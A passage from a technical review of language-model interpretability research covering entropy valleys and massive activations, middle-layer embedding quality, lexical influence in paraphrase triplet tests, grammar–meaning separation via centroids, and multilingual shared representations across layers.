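| 100 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The other 99 vectors do not change from row to row, so their own entropy stays at 4.60. Subtracting the mean would not help, because only one of the 100 tokens has the long vector. An entropy near zero therefore does not show that the tokens with content have moved closer together.

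The measurements fit the theorem well. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, entropy fell as the first token's vector grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual length. Layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the theorem's upper limit on entropy almost exactly matched the measured values inside the valley.

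Skean and colleagues found that entropy dropped markedly in the residual stream but only mildly in the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks, and took this to mean that the residual connections filter out noise. The theorem also suggests another explanation, since the same pattern would appear if an early layer wrote the extreme values once and they stayed in the running sum.

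To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B and left the other tokens' updates alone. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others. Normalised entropy, which is on a different scale from the entropy in the table, stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 85–100% to zero.

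Removing the valley in other models took more than one such change. Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations over several layers, and blocking the buildup in only one of those layers weakened the valley but did not remove it. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for all tokens, then shortens those of every token without massive activations.

A simpler test is to leave the beginning-of-sequence token out of the input. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), this eliminated massive activations in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models but only weakened them in Gemma 3. It also worsened next-token predictions in every Gemma model.

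Massive activations are more closely tied to the valley than to attention sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that sinks sometimes persisted after entropy had recovered. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared one or two layers before the sinks in Pythia and GPT-2, and at the same layer in Llama. It also found that the causal link between them depended on the architecture.

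Researchers have not settled whether models need massive activations. Sun and colleagues could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks by changing the model's design or training, without harming its language modelling. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that small models with a separate protected channel for their output rebuilt the massive activations inside that channel, and interprets this as evidence that the activations have a function. Both results could be right if the activations do something useful that a different design can achieve another way.

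Training a model to predict a sequence in order does not always produce a deep entropy valley. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that had narrower middle layers. Entropy collapsed in the middle layers of the ordinary model but not in those of the narrower one.

### Three phases and two kinds of task

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use massive activations to divide a model into three phases. The boundaries are approximate, and in some models the first phase lasts only one layer.

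| Phase | Relative depth | Attention | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens | High |
| Compression | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token | Low |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Often on the same token or the one before | Rises again |

The last phase begins when the vectors are closer in length, mostly because the ordinary tokens' vectors have grown. The first token's vector goes from being more than 1,000 times as long as the others to less than ten times as long.

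The researchers then compared the phases with performance on two kinds of task. They trained a linear classifier on each layer to answer multiple-choice questions or identify sentiment, and repeated the 32 MTEB tasks with larger models. Layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the network performed best. On the MTEB tasks, they beat the earliest and latest layers by 10% to 20%.

To test next-token prediction, they applied the unembedding matrix to every layer and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. They used the same method on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. In the larger models, accuracy hardly changed until about halfway through the layers and then rose, whereas a trained classifier did best on the same questions in the middle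 layers. So the best layer can depend on the method used to read out the answer, even when the data are the same.

According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, compression helps with embedding tasks because they depend on a few broad features, while generating text needs the detail that returns in the last phase. The best layers for embeddings overlap only loosely with the compression phase, since those layers span half the network and the phase spans about two thirds of it. In a model where entropy stays near its minimum from 20% to 85% of its depth, low entropy cannot explain why a layer at 50% gives better embeddings than one at 80%.

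The unembedding matrix is also designed for the last layer, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage. This probably doesn't fully explain the late improvement on multiple-choice questions, because fitting a separate map for each layer gave similar curves.

The ablation in Llama 3 8B could have tested this more directly, but the researchers measured its effect on entropy, vector length and attention, not on embeddings. If middle-layer embeddings were just as good without the massive activation, the valley could not explain their quality. A drop in quality would be harder to interpret because the ablation might have damaged the model in other ways.

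### Whether a token without content can help

Last-token pooling leaves the first token's vector out of the embedding, but mean pooling includes it unless the researcher excludes it. In the 100-token example, the first vector adds a component of length 10 to the mean, while the other 99 together add one of length 0.1. Two texts of this length with unrelated content would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, and dataset entropy would be close to zero.

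If all texts have the same number of tokens, this component is the same for all of them, so it does not change Euclidean distances or limit what a linear classifier can learn. If the number of tokens varies, the component has length 10 in a text of 100 tokens but 5 in one of 200, so Euclidean distances would mostly reflect the number of tokens. Including the long vector in the average can therefore make embeddings worse, and there is no obvious way it could improve them.

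Attention sinks could still improve the embedding indirectly. If they keep tokens from mixing too much, the vectors of the ordinary tokens may stay more distinct. The benefit would then come from less mixing, and low entropy would only be a side effect.

Curvature avoids much of this problem because it depends on angles, not lengths, and a long first vector affects only one of the 98 angles in a text of 100 tokens. Skean and colleagues found that curvature in the middle of Pythia fell during training and that it was among the measures most strongly related to embedding scores. These findings are better evidence that the middle layers reorganise the ordinary tokens than the drop in entropy is, although the problem of comparing layers within one model remains.

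### Measurements without the long vectors

To find out whether the ordinary tokens are compressed too, researchers have to leave out or shorten the long vectors. Three studies from 2026 did this and got different results.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the main direction. When they excluded the first token, the share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the apparent compression in that model came almost entirely from that token. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token.

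Long vectors at other positions could account for the remaining compression. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found additional sinks that emerge in the middle layers while models write out their reasoning. These sinks have vectors at least ten times as long as the average, and they point in a similar direction to the first token's vector. The ordinary tokens may also be somewhat compressed, since *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that their vectors gradually turn towards the sink's direction in deeper layers.

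Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, kept every token but rescaled all the vectors to the same length. The study pooled about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts, so its figures are neither prompt entropy nor dataset entropy. Rescaling raised the effective number of directions from 1.06 to 309 at layer 14 of the 28 in Qwen3-0.6B, but left it at about 192 at the last layer. The valley in the middle layers disappeared, and the vectors were more spread out at layer 14 than at the last layer.

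The comparison also depends on the formula. An alternative measure calculates the shares from the singular values instead of their squares, which gives less weight to the largest direction. On this measure, the rescaled vectors had 718 effective directions in the middle layer and 765 in the last. Skean and colleagues state that this measure can never give a higher count than the one based on squares, but they have the inequality reversed, because squaring makes unequal shares more unequal and so lowers the count.

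A wide spread does not indicate quality either. When Wang trained the model repeatedly on the same eight examples, its loss on new text was 75% higher than that of a normally trained version. Yet the effective number of directions in its last layer was 329, compared with 175 in the normal version.

*The Router Within* (2026) describes a way for a language model to choose from a library of instruction documents. The paper measured prompt entropy in a 64-layer Qwen model and still found the valley after dropping the longest vector from each document. Entropy rose through the first two thirds of the network, fell from 4.01 to 1.83 within one layer, reached its lowest point at layer 44 and then rose again.

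Layer 44 was the best of the six layers tested for finding documents when the method used two trained matrices, one for requests and one for documents. With plain cosine similarity, it was the second worst of 34, and the right document was among the top 20 about 50% of the time, compared with 92% at layer 60. The previous section described a similar difference between trained probes and nearest neighbours.

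Another long vector would cause this kind of sudden drop within one layer, and the paper removed only one per document. Any that remained could also explain why cosine similarity did so badly, and the trained matrices could have learned to ignore their direction. The paper did not test this. Its results show that a layer at the bottom of a valley can be useful for search, but not that compression makes it useful. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which the next section covers, finds that embeddings are not at their best where entropy is lowest.

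### Embedding models and base models

Most of these results come from base models, which were not trained specifically for embeddings. Jiang and colleagues compared six base models with 25 embedding models on texts from 30 MTEB tasks. They measured how the arrangement of the texts changed from layer to layer, but did not score each layer's embeddings.

For each layer, they found the subspace spanned by the main directions of the text vectors, and used the angles between subspaces to define a distance between layers. Any three consecutive layers then form a triangle with sides a, b and c and area A, and the curvature at the middle one is

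`κ = 4A / (a · b · c)`

This measure is zero if the path through the layers is straight. Skean and colleagues measure curvature along the tokens of a text within one layer, so the two measures are not comparable.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each text's nearest neighbours overlap between adjacent layers, dividing the number of neighbours found in both layers by the number found in either. The last column shows how much higher this overlap was in the last third of the layers than in the first third.

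| Models | Number | Relative depth of the sharpest turn | Increase in shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding models with bidirectional attention | 13 | 56% | 0.015 |
| Embedding models built on decoder-only models | 12 | 89% | 0.144 |
| Base models | 6 | 78% | 0.121 |

Only the bidirectional models had their sharpest turn near the middle. In the others, the sharpest turn came late, and neighbours were more stable in the later layers than in the early ones. The groups differ in size and training data as well as in the type of attention, so it is unclear from the table which of these matters.

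Embedding models usually produce their output from the last layer and are trained to make that output useful for comparing texts, so there is less reason to expect their middle layers to be better, even if the middle layers are better in base models. Jiang and colleagues found that embedding models tended to score higher on MTEB when the subspace at the last layer was further from the one at the start. The rank correlation averaged 0.64 and was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 tasks. This fits the idea that the whole network contributes to a good embedding, but an earlier layer could still score higher than the last.

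A layer can be important even if it changes neighbours very little. In a smaller test with five models and three tasks, Jiang and colleagues removed the layers that changed neighbours least, always keeping the first three and last three. Removing 10% of the other layers this way lowered scores by 15% on average, compared with 4% when they chose the layers at random.

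## Sentences that share words, grammar or meaning

Texts about the same thing tend to use the same words, so a layer can do well on many embedding benchmarks by matching vocabulary alone. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, researchers compare pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning with pairs that mean the same thing in different words. Shared words affect similarity at every depth, and in some models the middle layers are among the worst at distinguishing paraphrases from sentences that only share words.

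### A paraphrase against a lookalike

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), built their test from triplets of sentences:

- an anchor, such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building";
- a paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle";
- a distractor, "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building", which shares the anchor's words but not its meaning.

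At each layer, they make one vector per sentence, scale it to length 1 and measure Euclidean distances. A triplet succeeds if the anchor a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor d:

`dist(a, p) < min( dist(a, d), dist(p, d) )`

The success rate is the share of triplets that meet this condition. The distances in this example are invented:

| Layer | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to distractor | Paraphrase to distractor | Result |
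|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.62 | Failure |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 | Failure |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Success |

At layer 4, the distractor is much closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is, because it differs from the anchor by only one word. At layer 14, the anchor is closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor, but the triplet still fails because the paraphrase is closer to the distractor than to the anchor. If the three distances came in random order, a third of all triplets would succeed. A rate well below that means shared words are making the wrong pair closest. Rizwan and colleagues call such failures lexical influence.

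The triplets came from two collections. CounterFact contains unfinished statements of fact, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The researchers made 25 triplets for each of 5,000 facts, using the distractors that shared the most wording with the anchor. SugarCrepe++ supplied another 4,752 triplets of image captions, whose distractors replace or swap an object, an attribute or a relation. Some swaps keep every word. For example, a child who holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake becomes one who holds the cupcake and looks at the spoon. The averages of the starting vectors can then be identical, as with the two sentences about squares and rectangles, and if they are, the test must fail before the first layer.

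The study covered six models. Four were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, were embedding models. KaLM is a version of Gemma 3 12B in which tokens can attend in both directions.

### Shared words at every depth

Lexical influence weakened in the later layers but never disappeared. With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped around the middle of the network, then recovered and levelled off. With last-token pooling, it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers.

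Mean pooling generally did better than last-token pooling, especially on CounterFact, perhaps partly because of how the sentences there end. In the example from that collection, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from" but the paraphrase ends in "to", which puts last-token pooling at a disadvantage.

Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network, but success rose faster with it in the second half. Prompt wording mattered less. When Rizwan and colleagues tried four prompt formats with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, the curves had an average distance correlation of 0.993 with mean pooling and 0.78 with last-token pooling, where 1 is the maximum.

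The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor is about a different person or thing. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed and much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) reports an example in which a query had a similarity of 0.98 to its paraphrase and a lower similarity to a query about a different entity, although it shared more wording with the latter (0.60 against 0.35 on an overlap scale from 0 to 1). This is consistent with the embedding models' success when the person or object changes, but it provides little evidence about cases where only an attribute or a relation changes.

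Causal attention guarantees that wording has some effect on how similar two captions' vectors are. For example, the distractor for "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" replaces "open" with "closed". The first six words are the same, so in a decoder-only model their vectors are identical in both captions at every layer, and only the last three words can make the captions' average vectors differ. The paraphrase starts with "Individuals are positioned", so its vectors differ from the original's starting at the first word.

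One might expect lexical influence to be strongest where the words are easiest to read from the vectors. Rizwan and colleagues checked this with a probe that tries to recover each input token from its own vector `h`. The probe applies a trained linear map and compares the result with every token's row `e_v` in the embedding matrix:

`score(v) = cos(W · h + b, e_v)`

They trained one probe per layer on 50-token passages from Wikipedia. Token identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It became somewhat easier to recover in later layers, then harder again near the output. So the layers with the most lexical failures were also the ones where token identity was hardest to recover.

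These findings are compatible because the distances depend on each word's vector at the layer being measured. By the middle layers, the vector at "motorcycle" may no longer resemble the word's starting vector, but it has changed in much the same way in the anchor and the distractor. The two sentences can then still have similar vectors even though a probe has difficulty identifying their words.

Shared words also affect tools that rely on these vectors. BERTScore, a metric for summaries, compares the token vectors of two texts. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 documents and had a language model reuse each document's words in a text about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model gives to the text, did so in 20%.

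In another experiment, they changed 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B by editing its weights and then tested the model on unrelated facts. Its most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited facts, compared with 49.3% of those worded differently. Similar wording therefore made unwanted changes more likely, but most of them would have happened without it.

### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

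Skean and colleagues found that the best embeddings often came from near the middle of the network, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed this with larger models. Rizwan and colleagues used the same benchmark, MTEB, and found almost the opposite. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, dipped about 40% to 60% of the way through the network, and then recovered. The highest scores typically came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. In the embedding models, scores stayed level or rose slowly through the middle before climbing sharply.

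Part of the disagreement may come from how broadly each study defines the middle. The best range in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' results runs from 25% to 75% of the model's depth, so a score that peaks at 30% and dips at 50% would still peak within it. But differences in definition cannot explain why the late layers score higher than the middle ones in one study and lower in the others.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in *LLM-based Embeddings*. They cut long texts in two and used the vector of the first part to search for the second. Mean-pooled residual-stream vectors did best in the earliest layers, then got worse quickly and recovered only partly. The two parts of a long text tend to share names and technical terms, so vectors that reflect the particular words in a text probably do better at this task. The early peak is therefore weak evidence that those layers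 represent meaning, but the drop after it resembles the one Rizwan and colleagues report.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict, and the existing results already make some of them unlikely.

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Trained classifiers or plain similarity | The dip appears with both, so this is unlikely to be the cause |
| Choice of tasks | Clustering and reranking show no dip, but classification and sentence similarity do, and both sides tested those |
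| Type of attention | The dip also appears in KaLM, which has no causal mask |
| Pooling | In the triplet test, the dip is clearer with mean pooling; the benchmark scores use only one kind of pooling per model |
| Choice of models | The two sides used different models, and Gemma 3 behaves unusually in another study |
| A very long first-token vector in the mean | Only indirect evidence |

The choice of models may partly explain the benchmark dip that Rizwan and colleagues saw, although they also saw it in Llama 3.2. Half of the models they tested are versions of Gemma 3 12B, and a different study found a drop in that model too. Acevedo and colleagues, whose method the next part explains, measured how well the neighbours of English sentences matched the neighbours of their paraphrases. In Gemma 3 12B, the match peaked early and then fell to its lowest value, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7B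 had no such minimum. A long first-token vector is unlikely to have caused the drop, because Acevedo and colleagues used only the last three tokens of each sentence and clipped extreme values.

Measurements by Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the model matters more than the task. They calculated the distance between adjacent layers by comparing the main directions of the text vectors. In base models, this distance averaged 7.7 for classification texts and 8.0 for retrieval texts. In embedding models built on decoder-only models, the averages were 11.9 and 12.6, respectively. However, the number of directions varied from model to model, which also affects the distances.

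### What a long first token does to an average

Rizwan and colleagues' formula for mean pooling averages over all tokens, and they do not mention leaving out the first one. In many models, the mean would then include the very long vector described in the previous section. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the vector with the massive activation stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers, even though this model adds no special token at the start.

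Call this long vector `s`, and let `X` be the sum of all the other token vectors in a text of n tokens. The mean is `(s + X) / n`. Scaling it to length 1 cancels n. If `s` is much longer than `X` and at right angles to it, the distance between this text and another one with the sum `Y` is approximately

`‖X − Y‖ / ‖s‖`

The comparison therefore uses the sums of the ordinary vectors instead of their averages, and sums usually grow with the number of tokens. Suppose each ordinary vector has length 1 and points in the direction of its text's topic. A 10-token query is then 190/‖s‖ away from a relevant 200-token document, but only about 22/‖s‖ away from an irrelevant 20-token document whose topic direction is at right angles to the query's. A search would return the irrelevant document. The same effect would cause failures in the triplet test, because replacing one word usually leaves the number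 of tokens about the same, while a paraphrase may well be longer or shorter.

Zhang and colleagues report scores for Llama-2-7B that fit this explanation. The claims in SciFact are much shorter than the abstracts a search has to find, while the arguments in ArguAna are closer to each other in length.

| Vector for each text | SciFact | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of residual-stream vectors, second half of the layers | 0.23 | 47.80 |
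| Weighted mean of residual-stream vectors, last layer | 38.89 | 33.59 |
| Mean of value vectors, second half of the layers | 52.41 | 44.26 |

A value vector is what a token passes on to the tokens that attend to it. The model computes it from the token's rescaled vector, and the rescaling removes the difference in length between the first token's vector and the others. That could be why value vectors work well on both collections, while the ordinary mean fails only where the lengths differ. Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that value vectors better capture how a sentence affects what can follow it.

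They also found that the best layers for value vectors came fairly late. After comparing layers on separate data, they chose layers 20 to 27 of 32 in Llama-2 and five layers between 26 and 31 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. These layers are about 63% to 86% of the way through the models. With Qwen3, performance on most tasks dropped slightly in the middle-to-late layers before rising again.

However, the first token's long vector cannot explain the whole dip. Massive activations usually appear within the first fifth of the network, well before the dip. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary tokens begin to grow at 40% to 60% depth, which might help explain the recovery but not the initial fall in scores. KaLM also had a dip, although its entropy stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so a sudden change in how much one vector dominates is an unlikely cause there.

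The dip also appears without pooling. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of single words in Gemma 3 12B to identify which of 1,000 senses a word had. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and only partly recovered in later ones. Running MTEB on the same models with and without the first token would show how much of the conflict comes from pooling and how much from the models themselves.

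### Separating grammar from meaning

A distractor such as "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building" shares both words and grammar with the anchor. In a 2026 study of DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues examined grammar and meaning separately. They started with about 2,000 sentences of six to ten words, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". For each one, they collected sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars". They also collected a paraphrase, such as "The rules must be followed with care", and translations into six languages.

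The syntactic centroid is the average of the vectors of the sentences with the same grammar. These sentences differ in meaning, so averaging should largely cancel out their meanings and leave what the shared structure contributes. The semantic centroid is the average of the vectors of the six translations. Neither average includes the original sentence or its paraphrase.

To remove the grammar from a sentence vector `x`, the researchers subtract its projection onto the syntactic centroid `c`:

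`x' = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) · c`

If `x` is (3, 4) and `c` is (2, 0), the projection of `x` onto `c` is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). Subtracting the whole centroid `c` instead could create similarity, because two vectors with almost no component along `c` would both gain the component `−c`.

They then compared the neighbours of the original sentences with the neighbours of their partners, scoring the match as 1 minus the average information imbalance in the two directions. A score of 1 means the nearest neighbours always correspond, and 0 means they are unrelated.

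In DeepSeek-V3, sentences with the same grammar had similarity scores above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the last six token vectors end to end. When they averaged the vectors instead, which discards word order, the scores were above 0.4. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose in the central ones, and stayed fairly high until dropping at the last layer. Averaging raised it, probably because paraphrases put the same content in a different order. Meaning therefore becomes visible in the central layers of this model but is not confined to them.

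This test is easier than the triplet test because no distractor shares the sentence's words. The sentences with the same grammar shared only about 10% of their words with the originals, while paraphrases could share up to 65%. DeepSeek-V3's central layers could match paraphrases well on this test and still place "inside of a building" closer to "outside of a building" than to its paraphrase.

Removing the matching centroid greatly reduced both kinds of similarity. The effect on meaning similarity was strongest in the central layers. Removing an unrelated sentence's centroid usually had a smaller effect, which suggests that the centroids capture something specific. For grammar in the middle layers, however, removing the wrong centroid also had a strong effect on the joined vectors, which Acevedo and colleagues do not explain.

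They also found that removing the semantic centroid hardly changed the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the syntactic centroid clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. They suggest that structure carries some of the meaning, for instance through the position of a noun relative to the verb.

Two further tests gave slightly different results. In one, a linear classifier had to identify which of 96 part-of-speech sequences a sentence followed. The other measured how often the right paraphrase was among the three closest by cosine similarity. The figures are for each test's best layer.

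| Model | Test | Nothing removed | Semantic centroid removed | Syntactic centroid removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Grammar | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | Grammar | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2-7B | Paraphrase | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Grammar | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Paraphrase | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

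In this test, removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases slightly easier to find in all three models, although it had made the paraphrases' neighbourhoods less similar. How far meaning depends on grammar is therefore still uncertain. The evidence on whether grammar depends on meaning is clearer, since removing the semantic centroid left the grammar scores unchanged in every model.

The drop in grammar accuracy to 0.10 or 0.01 probably exaggerates how completely the method removes grammar. The method removes the centroid of each sentence's own grammatical pattern, so the correct answer determines what is removed. The researchers trained the classifier on unaltered vectors, then tested it on vectors that lacked the direction pointing to that answer. A classifier trained on the altered vectors might still recover the pattern. Removing all 96 syntactic centroids from every sentence would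 be a fairer test.

The centroids also leave most of each vector unexplained. After subtracting the average of all sentence vectors, Acevedo and colleagues calculated how much of a sentence vector's squared length lies along its two centroids. The syntactic share was larger in the first layers and the semantic share in the central ones, but together they were at most about 40%. The rest may include information about the particular words, and grammar and meaning that a simple average does not capture.

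## The same sentence in different languages

Unlike most paraphrases, a translation may share no words with the original. "Every square is a rectangle" and its German translation, "Jedes Quadrat ist ein Rechteck", have no word in common, so if a layer gives them similar vectors, shared words are unlikely to be the reason. Many studies find that translations are most alike in the middle layers. Researchers disagree about whether the model represents them there in something close to English or as concepts independent of any language. The language of the input also remains easy to detect in every layer.

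### How the test works

Researchers run parallel sentences, which have the same meaning in different languages, through the model. They extract one vector per sentence at each layer and check whether the vectors group by meaning or by language.

Because of anisotropy, a high similarity between translations means little without a baseline. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) therefore compares each Finnish news sentence with its English translation and with 50 randomly chosen English sentences.

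Translations still share some surface cues, such as names and numbers, and related languages have many similar words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares translations of mathematical problems, points out that translation also changes how the tokenizer splits a problem and may change how the model represents the mathematics.

Like the paraphrase test that Acevedo and colleagues used, this test usually includes no sentences with similar wording but different meanings, so a layer can score well by capturing only the topic. A harder test would measure whether a layer's representation of "Every square is a rectangle" is closer to that of its German translation than to that of "Every rectangle is a square".

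### A shared region in the middle

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, compared English with Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, representing each sentence by the vector at its last token. They found each English sentence's five nearest neighbours among the other English sentences, did the same for its translation within the other language, and counted how many of the neighbours were translations of each other. This is mutual nearest-neighbour alignment applied to two languages instead of two models. The overlap peaked in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and Mistral 7B.

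In a plot of the vectors along their two main directions, the languages formed separate groups in the early layers, moved together towards the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed fairly close to English throughout. Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with English even in the middle layers.

They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish translations from unrelated pairs, and it was right about 70% of the time or more in most layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier received the two vectors joined end to end. It could only add a score for one to a score for the other, so it could not compare them. Its success may come from differences between the two sets of sentences.

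Tezuka and Inoue then looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, that move a vector towards the shared region. Switching off 1,000 of them, or 0.2% of all neurons, greatly reduced the difference in similarity between translations and unrelated pairs, while switching off random neurons hardly affected it. Llama 3 8B also got worse at answering questions. On questions it had originally answered fairly well, its average score of about 0.65 fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Yet Italian and Dutch kept more of their alignment with English than Japanese and Korean did. The neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but the loss of alignment does not explain the lower scores well.

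Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, measured the grouping directly, using the silhouette score. For each vector, `a` is its average distance to the other members of its group, and `b` is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

`s = (b − a) / max(a, b)`

If `a` is 2 and `b` is 6, the score is 0.67. If the vector is closer to another group than to its own, the score is negative. Yang and colleagues calculated the average score twice at each layer. The first time, each group contained all the requests in one language, and the second time, it contained all the translations of one request. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for language was high at both ends of the network and low in the middle, while the score for meaning was low at both ends and high in the middle. They call the layer with the largest difference the semantic bottleneck:

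`L_s = argmax_l ( S_meaning(l) − S_language(l) )`

In any model, some layer must have the largest difference, so finding a bottleneck layer proves nothing by itself. The opposite shapes of the two curves are better evidence. Yang and colleagues report similar patterns in models of other sizes and designs.

Both studies used models that other organisations had trained, so it is hard to tell whether the shared region depends on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward network from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, so researchers can examine what each one responds to. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

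For each feature, they counted how many text sequences in each of five languages activated it. If `p_i` is the share of these sequences that are in language i, the feature's multilingual score is

`H = −(Σ p_i ln p_i) / ln 5`

A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. The researchers weighted the scores by how often each feature was active. In 12-layer models similar to GPT-2, the weighted scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data.

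In another model, trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, the score rose and fell in the same way and peaked at layers 5 and 6. A shared region can therefore develop without English or any dominant language. A four-layer model trained on children's stories had similar scores at every layer. The pattern may require a deeper network, but this model also differed in size and training data.

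A high multilingual score does not guarantee that a feature represents meaning, since a feature for commas would also score close to 1. The examples that Harrasse and colleagues traced in detail are more convincing evidence that features represent meaning. When a model completed a sentence such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle-layer features that contributed to the prediction responded to several languages. This sharing sometimes started as early as the first layer if the tokenizer had kept the words whole. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the early layers had to put back together.

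### English or concepts

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, whose training data were about 90% English. One of their prompts listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", so the model had to supply the Chinese word for "flower". They read the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to vectors from layers before the last. In the first half of the network, no suitable word was likely. Then the English word "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

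Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. They reject the more obvious interpretation, that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. They measured how closely a vector points towards the rows of the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those rows point towards one another. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, this figure stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of a middle-layer vector therefore has little effect on which word the lens shows.

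*OpenSeal* (2026) found an English phase around layer 24 in two 7-billion-parameter models as they filled in missing Chinese words. The phase was present across checkpoints saved during training. Examples like this show that the pattern is more general, but they cannot show what causes it, because the English words fit both explanations.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, go further than Wendler and colleagues and argue that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. For words that carry a lot of meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the lens first showed something close to English. They also tried to influence the output by adding a vector to the model's activations, which worked better when they calculated the vector from English text than from text in the language of the input and output. This second result does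 not depend on the lens, but it could have another explanation. Models have seen more English, so a vector calculated from English text may be a cleaner estimate of the same concept.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a concept can be separated from its language. If it can, the vector for a word is roughly the sum of a part for the concept, `z_C`, and a part for the language, `z_i`. Averaging the vectors for the same word in k languages then gives

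`z_C + (1/k) · Σ z_i`

Averaging the representations across languages preserves the concept and blends the languages. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a mixture that the model cannot use.

The researchers averaged the vectors for a word such as "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts. They inserted the result into a prompt that asked Llama 2 to translate a different word, "lemon", from French into Chinese. The model then gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", higher than when the vector came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same language brought no such improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. Combining languages also helped in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

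This is strong evidence that the model can use a concept separately from the language of the prompt, at least for simple nouns. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model works through English. If the model first turned every word into something like its English equivalent, the five vectors would also agree and their average would work just as well.

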